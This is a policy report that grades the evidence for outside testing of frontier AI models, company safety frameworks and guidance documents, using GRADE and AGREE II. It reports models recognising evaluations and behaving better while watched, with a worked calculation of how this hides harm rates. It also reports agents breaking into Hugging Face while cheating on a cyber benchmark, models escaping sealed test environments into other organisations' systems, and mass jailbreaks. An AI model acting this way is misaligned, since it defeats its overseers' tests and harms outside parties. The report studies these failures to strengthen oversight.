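The best public experiment on biological danger tests only whether a model can help. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

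The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and scored the samples without knowing who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although chance could explain that difference (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

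A panel using GRADE would probably lower its rating of this trial from high to moderate for imprecision. The risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and its finding of no significant difference does not rule out danger.

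The panel would probably lower the rating again for indirectness. Developers have since replaced the models tested, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and no participant had to combine the tasks into one project. That would leave low certainty about how much today's models would help a novice.

The trial is still a good model for other researchers, because its design could produce a disappointing or surprising result. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, which is a reason for caution when relying on expert opinion about biological risk.

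The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. Blind scoring and a registered outcome also left little room for influence. But a finding that novices got little help suits the Forum's members, so anyone who cites the trial should mention the funding.

If the trial had been ten times larger and had shown that AI tripled novices' success, a panel would be confident of the hazard. It would still not know whether an outside team would have noticed the hazard before release, or whether the developer would have acted on the team's report. The trial was also too slow to serve as a release test. Its last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the participants finished.

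### Evidence that a test measures the hazard

The same trial casts doubt on the written tests that many evaluators use. Leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet they helped novices only modestly with lab work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. They struggled to get correct answers from the models for tasks such as choosing DNA fragments, and novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

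An outside team could repeat a company's written test, get exactly the same score, and still reach the wrong conclusion about novices. The team's independence corrects for the company's wish to see a good result, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing. The team can correct for that only if it is free to choose another test.

Readers often can't check the choice of test either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published alongside three models in spring 2025. These reports were among the most detailed available, but each included useful details that the other two left out.

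Outside testing is also harder when a model can detect that it is being tested. When Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour, tested Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being evaluated. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. Apollo deserves credit for reporting an inconclusive result, but a company could still have obtained a certificate saying only that outsiders had tested its model.

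### Evidence that outside testing prevents harm

Nobody has compared the harm from models that outsiders tested with the harm from models that outsiders did not test, so the available evidence is a handful of cases.

The most relevant evidence comes from governments. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems during tests before release, and that the developers then addressed them. This is what supporters of outside testing hope will happen. Brundage and colleagues do not say how many problems the institutes found, how serious they were, or whether the developers would soon have found them on their own.

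Other cases bear less directly on testing before release. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. But the models were already public, and the testers were competitors. Casper and Mindermann describe a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 systems already in use. Outsiders can evidently find flaws that developers miss, but the results also suggest that many flaws can survive testing before release.

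Developers could produce better evidence cheaply by publishing how far the findings of their own staff and an outside team overlap. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the staff find *a* flaws, the outsiders independently find *b*, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

The following numbers are invented.

| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
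|---|---|---|
| Flaws that staff found | 40 | 40 |
| Flaws that outsiders found | 25 | 25 |
| Flaws on both lists | 20 | 5 |
| Flaws that only outsiders found | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 200 |
| Estimated flaws that nobody found | 5 | 140 |

When the two teams' findings overlapped a lot, the outsiders added little because few flaws were left to find. When the overlap was small, they added 20 flaws and, more importantly, gave the company a reason to think that another 140 remained. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but in practice both teams will find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. A high estimate is therefore stronger evidence that many flaws remain than a low estimate is that few do.

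Brundage and colleagues also argue from other industries. The US aviation regulator let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. But Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, did have an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing a valuable client if its audit was strict. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. These examples make it plausible that checks help when the checker is independent and may not help otherwise, but aircraft parts and company accounts are very indirect evidence about AI models.

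### Harm from the tests themselves

A guideline panel also has to look for side effects. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that during cyber evaluations its models had reached the open internet from test environments it had believed were sealed, then got into other organisations' systems (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). An outside firm ran some of the tests that went wrong, so these accidents count against outside testing as well as the companies' own.

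The accidents are also evidence about the hazard, because a model that enters a real company's network shows its ability more directly than any benchmark score could.

The guidance on outside testing contained little warning that a test might reach other organisations by accident. The Frontier Model Forum asked for "secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities", but only in a closing list of areas for further development. Where it discussed the security of testers, it meant their ability to keep a developer's information confidential. Casper and Mindermann's section on secure evaluation infrastructure covered how to protect the developer's intellectual property and the tester's questions. Neither discussion mentioned organisations that a test might reach by accident. Casper and Mindermann came closer to a warning elsewhere, when they called for research on confining agents so that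 the agents' mistakes stay contained, but they presented this as advice on designing agents rather than testing them.

The Hugging Face case also shows a weakness in the clinical question, because OpenAI's agents were internal and a check shortly before public release would have come too late. Outsiders can still help after an incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, documented what had happened, and METR later investigated Anthropic's incidents.

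### Time, access and secrecy

Outside tests cost money and can delay a product. Brundage and colleagues report that testers rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Most have the same access as ordinary customers. Some have also faced strict limits on the number of requests, or had the company change the model halfway through the test. A short test under these conditions adds little expense or delay, but testers may miss many problems.

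Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, with access to several versions of the model and limited internal information. They can catch mistakes but probably not deliberate deception. At the next level, they spend at least several months, interview staff, read records of decisions and see part of the model's inner workings. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the next one, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels, which aim to detect deception, are not yet feasible.

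An audit that takes months can't precede every release. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals, and add shorter reviews when the company releases a model or has a serious incident. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate report on its main product could miss an internal tool with wider permissions and weaker safeguards.

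To protect developers' intellectual property, the Forum wants testers to receive "only the minimum information necessary". But a tester may not know which information is necessary until she has seen it.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Agreements followed within about two months. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October Reuters report, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describe the terms.

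| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Limited to a narrow investigation | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
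| Publication | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms are much better than the few days of customer-level access that many testers get. Apollo's are more restrictive in one important way, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

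The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must not hold its shares or receive funding from it. That condition is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying Accenture, unless it applies only to some evaluators.

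Outside evaluators' access also depends on staff feeling free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Either way, employees who heard about the dismissals may now be more careful about what they tell METR or Apollo.

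### A graded recommendation

No guideline panel has rated this evidence. The ratings below are judgements made for this report, following GRADE's rules as far as they fit.

| Outcome | Evidence | Certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less severe harm after release | Analogies with aviation and accounting | Very low | No comparison of tested and untested models |
| More serious flaws repaired before release | Cases from government institutes | Low | No control group, although the flaws had presumably survived some of the developer's own tests |
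| Accidents during cyber tests | The breaches disclosed in 2026 | High that they occur; very low on how often | Such breaches can't happen without a test, but nobody has published the number of tests |
| Cost and delay | Accounts from testers and developers | Low | Few figures, and both groups have an interest |

Researchers could calculate the rate of bowel injuries after colonoscopy because they knew how many people had had the procedure. Without a count of cyber tests, nobody can tell whether breaches are rare or common.

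Severe harm is critical to the decision, so the overall certainty is very low. GRADE nevertheless permits a strong recommendation on weak evidence in special circumstances, for example when a patient will probably die without treatment. Supporters of outside testing could argue that a possible catastrophe is comparable. But the danger to a dying patient is not in doubt, whereas the evidence of danger from AI is weak for biology and stronger for cyber attacks. A conditional recommendation in favour is easier to defend:

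> **Conditional recommendation, very low certainty.** When a developer's own tests place a new model near or above a capability threshold, or cannot rule that out, the head of safety appoints an outside team that has no other significant business with the company. At least 20 business days before the planned release, the team receives the version intended for release, a version without safety filters, and the developer's own results. The team chooses its own tests. Before deciding on the release, the responsible executive answers each serious finding in writing. The developer then publishes the team's name, how much access and time it had, and what it could not test. The developer also publishes how many serious flaws each side found, how many both found, and how many the developer fixed.

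The period of 20 business days comes from the European code. The counts let outsiders estimate how many flaws remain, and a regulator could check the written answers against the date of release.

A developer could reasonably decline outside testing if its model closely resembles one that outsiders have recently tested, or if the only available team lacks the necessary skill. In either case, it should publish its reason. Citizens might weigh the matter differently, since they would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model and lose little from a delay. A legislature could therefore make outside testing compulsory, as the EU code nearly does for its signatories, even if it has no better evidence than anyone else.

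The accidents justify firmer advice on how to run the tests:

> **Strong recommendation, moderate certainty.** Before anyone tests a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, a security engineer who did not build the test environment checks that the model cannot reach outside systems. The engineer repeats the check after every change to the environment. During the test, a named person watches for attempts by the model to leave the environment and has the authority to stop the test. The developer and any outside firm agree in writing who does each job, and keep the signed results of every check.

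The certainty is moderate because the danger is real and closing the internet connection blocks the obvious route, but nobody has measured how often such checks fail. Almost any informed person would use a second engineer's time to keep the model from breaking into a stranger's network. This rule would not cover a test that needs the live internet, and the organisers of such a test would have to get permission from everyone whose systems the model might access.

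Developers could soon improve some of these ratings. If they published the overlap counts for ten releases, a panel might have moderate certainty that outsiders find serious flaws that staff miss. If they also published how many cyber tests they run, the panel could estimate the accident rate. The rating for severe harm would probably stay very low for years, because catastrophes are too rare to count.

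## Revising the guidance and checking whether developers follow it

Guidance writers need a plan for revising their advice, because a rating of very low certainty should change when better evidence arrives. Most existing documents have some arrangement for this. Guidance writers also need to know whether developers follow the advice, and the evidence on that comes mainly from outsiders who grade the companies.

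### How often the documents change

The two Singapore conferences took place almost 13 months apart, and the second text followed the first by about 14 months. The Berkeley researchers apparently planned to update their general-purpose profile every year. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, a notice from a University of California research institute, calls version 1.1 the "first annual update". That version appeared in January 2025, and no second update seems to have followed by October 2026. Barrett and colleagues direct readers to a web page for the latest version.

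The AI Office will review the EU code at least every two years, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, so the first review should come by about mid-2027. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already included an appendix of recommendations on reviewing and adapting the code.

The Frontier Model Forum lists one date for each of its briefs and no version numbers. Five of the briefs labelled "preliminary" or "early" are more than a year old, and the list includes no revised or final edition of any of them. The Forum seems to update its advice by publishing another paper. It issued a brief on thresholds in February 2025 and a longer report on the same subject four months later, but it doesn't say on the list whether the report replaces the brief.

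Models change faster than any of these documents. The introduction to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, describes several developments from the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. In June, Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. Guidance published in January 2026 and due for review in January 2027 would have missed all of this. Even the index had trouble keeping up, because the institute chose its companies from a leaderboard of 11 April and DeepSeek released a new model before the results came out in July.

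A yearly review can still suit some of the advice. Instructions for a particular test may be out of date by the next model, while a rule that a named executive must approve each release could last for decades. The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* are consistent with this. A company that copied its competitors' best provisions would score 75% for risk governance but only 39% for risk analysis, possibly because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but not methods for analyzing AI risks. A separate review date for each recommendation therefore works better than one date for the whole document.

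### Events that should bring a revision forward

Besides new studies, which guideline panels already follow, writers of AI guidance have to watch for new models, incidents and laws.

| Event | What the writers should re-examine |
|---|---|
| A model does something that the advice assumed no model could do | The description of the threat, and the safeguards matched to it |
| A standard test stops giving useful results | Every recommendation that relies on the test |
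| A developer follows the advice and a serious incident happens anyway | The recommendation that should have prevented it |
| A good study contradicts an assumption | The rating of the evidence, then the advice |
| A new legal duty takes effect | Wording that companies may copy into binding documents |

A publisher could name one person to check for these events each month, and promise that within 30 days the writers will revise the advice, attach a warning to it or explain why it still stands.

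A revision made after an event may weaken the rules instead of improving them. Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing their earlier thresholds. Such a company may have learned that the threshold was badly chosen, or it may have moved an inconvenient limit. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports this case and points out that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate change from a weakening unless the company publishes a change log with reasons. Guidance should also come with a change log that gives reasons and shows the old wording next to the new.

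### An example of advice that events overtook

The Forum's 2024 advice to test with multiple kinds of prompts was good for models that responded to a test as they would to any other request, but it is no longer enough for models that detect a test and behave differently during it.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2% of real tasks, and its developer will release it if the rate in tests is below 0.5%. Testers give it 1,000 tasks in many wordings. If the model can't tell the tests from real use, the testers should see about 20 harmful actions, and the developer holds the model back. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, they should see about two, a rate of 0.2%, and the developer releases it.

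More prompts don't help. With 10,000 tasks the testers would see about 20 harmful actions, which is still 0.2%, and they would be more confident in the wrong figure. Varied wording corrects for quirks of phrasing, but it can't correct a bias that all the wordings share. If *r* is the share of tests that the model recognises, then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − *r*).

Testers could recover the true rate by dividing the measured rate by 1 − *r*, but they don't know *r*. Counting how often the model's output mentions being tested can underestimate *r*, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. If the model mentioned the test in 60% of runs, testers would calculate a corrected rate of 0.2% ÷ 0.4, or 0.5%, which is a quarter of the true rate.

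Under a revised recommendation, testers would still vary their prompts. They would also remove cues that reveal the test, report the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested, and call a good result inconclusive if that share was high. Casper and Mindermann list fewer cues and closer monitoring among possible solutions but don't claim that they work reliably. The new advice should therefore be conditional and have an early review date.

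### What would show that a document changed conduct

Suppose a guidance document recommends that an outside team test each new model before release. Four kinds of evidence could show that it had some effect:

- **Citation.** A company lists the document in its safety framework. Somebody there knew that it existed.
- **Adoption.** The framework promises outside testing. The company has accepted the advice on paper.
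- **Practice.** The outside team confirms that it got access in time and that the developer answered its findings.
- **Outcome.** Released models cause less serious harm than they would have without the tests.

Citations are easy to count but mean little. The goal is to reduce harm, but nobody has measured whether any of these documents does so. Most published studies measure whether developers adopt the guidance.

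The simplest measure of adoption is how many companies have published a safety framework, as they committed to do in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists 12 companies that had done so and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Two thirds is a respectable rate for a voluntary promise, but the count does not distinguish vague frameworks from detailed ones.

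### What the scores measure

The assessors scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria to tell vague frameworks from detailed ones. One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. The assessors published a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%.

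All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they will tolerate. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. These practices are routine in banking and aviation. Campos and colleagues had recommended linking a stated risk tolerance to safeguards, but there is little sign in the scores that companies had done so.

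The criteria come from that same framework, and Campos is one of the assessors. The low scores therefore show that companies don't do what this group recommends, but they aren't independent evidence that the companies are unsafe. The group's organisation, SaferAI, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, a connection the assessors disclose. G42's framework came third with 24%. SaferAI's advice may have improved it, or the assessors may have found it easier to credit a text that used their own terms, but one such company isn't enough to tell.

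The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct more broadly. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew.

| | Framework scores (2025) | *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 9 |
| Items | 65 criteria in four areas | 37 indicators in six areas |
| Evidence | Published frameworks only | Public documents, news reports, benchmarks and a survey that five companies answered |
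| Weighting | Fixed in advance | Left to each expert |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

The two assessments can rank companies differently because they measure different things, and a company can make firmer written promises than a competitor while doing less. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's (21% against 20%), but the index gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

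Some of the index's indicators measure willingness to cooperate more than safety. For example, a company gets credit for signing the EU code and for answering the institute's own survey. Two of the seven experts, Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj, sit on the Singapore steering committee, as does Max Tegmark of the institute. The index's grades for safety frameworks also use SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so they don't independently confirm SaferAI's scores.

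Changes in grades between editions should also be interpreted with care. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, but part of the fall may come from changes in the assessment. Since the previous edition, the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel.

### Promises and practice

All of these assessors depend heavily on what companies publish, so they will misjudge a developer whose staff are more or less careful than its framework suggests. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

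Mistral AI signed the EU code, which requires a safety framework for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral and ranked it last. The company may have given one to the AI Office privately, or it may believe that none of its models carries systemic risk.

The index offers some direct evidence of practice:

- None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its assessed flagship model helps people cause harm, although expert groups have recommended such trials for years.
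- OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. It could truthfully say that outsiders had tested the model before release, while its own staff had already been using it.
- Meta's policy on whistleblowers scored reasonably well, but the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims. Embedded evaluators could do so if their contracts let them report which promises a company kept.

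### Anthropic's change of policy

Companies can also adopt a practice and later drop it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

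One expert on the index panel wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade in that area, because it defines thresholds in detail, names a responsible officer and provides for outside review of risk reports. An overall grade can therefore hide the loss of an important commitment. The panel also found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Reporting on the index, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

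The argument for the change resembles the case for a marginal baseline, since a careful company that stops alone leaves the market to less careful ones. A company that no longer intends to keep a pledge should also say so. But the pledge mattered most when competitors were catching up, since a company with a long lead loses little by pausing. If four companies will each stop only when the other three do, all four may continue even though each would prefer a joint pause.

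A conditional pledge could still work if the conditions were clear. By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, but the Future of Life Institute observes that their proposals do not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A guidance document could propose answers to all three.

The retreat also creates a problem for authors who base guidance on existing practice. Before Anthropic's change, METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 frameworks. An author who repeats the count may find that such conditions have become less common and leave them out. The guidance would then present the companies' retreat as advice to other companies. To avoid this, an author can record the earlier practice, who dropped it and what reason they gave.

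### Could existing methods have prevented recent incidents?

Better guidance on new techniques will achieve little if developers already have the methods to prevent most incidents. Casper and Mindermann suggest that they do, but the strength of the claim varies. In the executive summary, they say that "many" recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. In a later chapter, they say that some "likely" were, through prompting, fine-tuning, red teaming and monitoring. In the conclusion, they mention "some prominent" incidents that researchers had known how to mitigate for years. None of these passages includes a case-by-case analysis.

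Developers' own accounts and the experience of other companies allow a rough check.

| Incident | Existing method | Evidence | Preventable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users and affirmed unhealthy behaviour | Test for flattery before release | OpenAI's evaluations missed the problem, which researchers had described in 2023 | Probably |
| Users made sexual images of real people with commercial AI products | Refusals and filters | Most closed models from reputable developers refuse such requests | Mostly |
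| Users did the same with open-weight models | Filtering of training data | Users can remove most safeguards after release | Not reliably |
| Attackers used Claude to automate cyber attacks in 2025 | Monitoring of accounts | Anthropic says it detected and blocked the attempt | Partly, since monitoring acts only once misuse has begun |
| Models escaped from cyber evaluations in 2026 | Independent check of the test environment | Anthropic had believed its environments were sealed | Probably |

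The commercial image tools are the clearest case, because competitors were already using the safeguards that the careless companies lacked. The table supports a claim about some incidents, but a claim about many would require a count of incidents that includes those for which no good method exists.

Post-incident statements are also weak evidence by themselves. A developer may call a failure unforeseeable to avoid blame, or attribute it to one missing test so it can reassure customers that the problem is fixed. Nearly any accident also looks avoidable in hindsight.

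Investigators could reduce both problems by comparing releases that led to incidents with similar releases that didn't, as epidemiologists compare patients with healthy people. Suppose developers had skipped a certain test in 15 of 20 releases with an incident. If they had also skipped it in 14 of 20 releases without one, the missing test explains very little. If they had skipped it in only five of those 20, the odds of a skipped test would be nine times as high among the releases with incidents. That would be good reason to suspect the test matters, but it would not prove it, because companies that skip one test may be careless in other ways.

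Casper and Mindermann write that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck, even though the document they coordinated asks for more research funding. This gives the claim some credibility. They want stronger incentives and accountability for developers that neglect known methods.

### Why shared practice does not prove influence

Most frontier developers may come to do what a guidance document recommends for reasons unrelated to the document. Five of the nine companies in the index had published and updated safety frameworks by June 2026, some time after the Forum's brief on what such frameworks should contain. But legal deadlines in the EU and the US were approaching, so companies would have needed frameworks even without the Forum. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks came before the brief and influenced it.

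A comparison with companies outside the Forum helps a little. The following numbers are invented, and show how many companies follow one recommendation.

| | Before the brief | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Six members | 3 | 5 |
| Six other developers | 1 | 3 |

The other developers improved as much as the members did, so the members' increase may not be due to the brief. A common cause, such as a new law or an alarming incident, may explain both increases. But the other developers can download the brief too, so it could also have influenced all 12. With so few companies, we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

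Authors can make their influence easier to trace by including distinctive details. Many companies might independently decide to audit their AI agents' permissions, but if several start monthly audits of exactly 20 randomly chosen tasks after a guidance document recommends that number, they probably got the idea from the document. Companies could also state in their change logs which advice led to each revision.

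The strongest evidence would come from an experiment inside one company. A developer with 40 teams that use AI agents could give new written advice to 20 of them, chosen at random, and to the rest three months later. Before then, security staff who don't know which teams have the advice would check how many of each team's agents have more access than they need. If 14 of the teams with the advice and six of the others passed, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The other teams would wait only three months for the advice, though the result would apply to just one company and one piece of advice.

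## Scoring the documents as clinical guidelines are scored

The assessors described so far graded what AI companies promise and do. Medical researchers also grade the guidance itself, usually with AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation), a set of 23 items on how a panel produced a guideline and how fully it reported its work. According to *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II*, it is the most commonly applied and most comprehensively validated tool of its kind. A 2013 review had counted 40 such tools. Applying AGREE II to AI guidance helps separate the medical requirements that the guidance's writers could meet now from those that depend on evidence nobody has.

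### How AGREE II works

An international group of guideline developers and researchers released the first version of the AGREE instrument in 2003. The manual for the current version is the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009). The current version has 23 items in six domains. The items have not changed since 2010, according to *AGREE II Instrument*, a web page by the AGREE Research Trust, which now maintains the tool.

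| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | The guideline's aim, its questions and the people it covers |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | Who sat on the panel, what the public wanted, and who should use the advice |
| Rigour of development | 8 | How the panel found and judged evidence, reached its advice, had it reviewed and will update it |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific advice, clear options, and key points that are easy to find |
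| Applicability | 4 | Obstacles, practical tools, costs, and ways to check use |
| Editorial independence | 2 | The influence of funders and the panel's competing interests |

Each appraiser scores every item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A 1 means that the guideline has no relevant information or reports it very poorly, and a 7 means that the reporting is exceptional and meets all the manual's criteria. The appraisers add up the scores in a domain and convert the total to a percentage of the possible range:

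domain score = (obtained − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

In the manual's example, four appraisers score the three items on scope and purpose, and their totals of 17, 19, 9 and 8 add up to 53. The minimum possible score is 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 and the maximum is 7 × 3 × 4 = 84, so the domain score is (53 − 12) / (84 − 12) = 41/72, or 57%.

The first two appraisers alone would have produced a score of 83% and the other two 31%, so the combined score of 57% doesn't reflect any appraiser's opinion. The AGREE Next Steps Consortium recommends at least two appraisers and preferably four. Such disagreement is also a reason to publish the individual scores.

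Appraisers keep the six domain percentages separate. If they added them together, clear writing could make up for a sponsor's hidden influence. There is also no pass mark because, as the AGREE Research Trust explains, people use the tool for different purposes and the importance of each domain depends on the context.

### Three documents, two domains

Rigour of development and editorial independence cover most of what separates a clinical guideline from ordinary expert advice. The table shows scores on both for the Forum's 2025 report on thresholds, the 2026 Singapore Consensus and version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile. The scores are one reader's and are only illustrative. A proper appraisal would need at least two appraisers working independently.

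Only the Berkeley profile consists mainly of recommendations. For the other two documents, the Forum's account of which risks belong in a safety framework and the research priorities from Singapore are scored as the recommendations.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and Mindermann | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Systematic search | **1.** Describes no search | **2.** Name one main source, but no databases, dates or search terms | **2.** Mention a literature review without details |
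| 8. Criteria for selecting evidence | **2.** Covers its members' frameworks; no rule for other sources | **2.** Limit the subject to technical research on general-purpose AI; no rule for choosing studies | **3.** List seven criteria for including advice, but none for including studies |
| 9. Strengths and limits of the evidence | **2.** Concedes that evidence is limited; appraises no study | **4.** Set out the advantages and challenges of evaluations; no ratings | **3.** Explain why some topics are not ready for advice; no ratings |
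| 10. Method of reaching the advice | **1.** Does not explain how it identified a consensus | **3.** Describe rounds of comments, but no rule for decisions | **4.** Describe workshops, interviews and public drafts, then rely on their own judgement |
| 11. Benefits and harms | **4.** Weighs two ways of setting a risk baseline, without data | **3.** State what is at stake in each policy area, with less on drawbacks | **4.** Weigh the value of open models against misuse, mostly in words |
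| 12. Link between advice and evidence | **3.** Links each company's position to its framework; cites no study for the agreed risks | **4.** Cite sources for many priorities without grading them | **4.** List resources beside the advice, many of them other guidance |
| 13. External review | **1.** Reports none before publication; invites comments afterwards | **2.** Took comments from participants, who are also contributors | **4.** Thank about 100 commenters by name; no summary of their comments |
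| 14. Procedure for updating | **2.** Promises further reports, but no review date for this one | **3.** Updated the 2025 text and list the changes; no date for the next edition in the account of the process | **5.** Plan annual updates and list topics for them |
| **Rigour of development** | **17%** | **31%** | **44%** |
| 22. Influence of the funder | **2.** Discloses members' fees elsewhere; no statement on their influence | **2.** Name the organisers, but no funder alongside them | **4.** Name two funders; no statement on their influence |
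| 23. Competing interests | **1.** Names no authors | **2.** Give affiliations only | **2.** Give affiliations only |
| **Editorial independence** | **8%** | **17%** | **33%** |

The Forum's eight scores for rigour add up to 16. With one appraiser, the lowest possible total is 8 and the highest is 56, so the percentage is (16 − 8) / (56 − 8) = 8/48, or 17%.

A low score shows poor reporting, not necessarily poor work. The Forum's staff could have searched the literature for months and would still get a 1 on the first item, because they didn't describe any search. Conversely, Barrett and colleagues get a 5 for planning annual updates, although no second update seems to have appeared.

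Some of the scores depend on how an appraiser reads the manual, which does not count members of the development group as outside reviewers. The conference participants in Singapore commented on the draft and are also listed as contributors. Another appraiser might regard the small writing team as the development group and the other participants as reviewers. If she gave the Singapore document a 5 for external review instead of a 2, its rigour score would rise from 31% to 38%.

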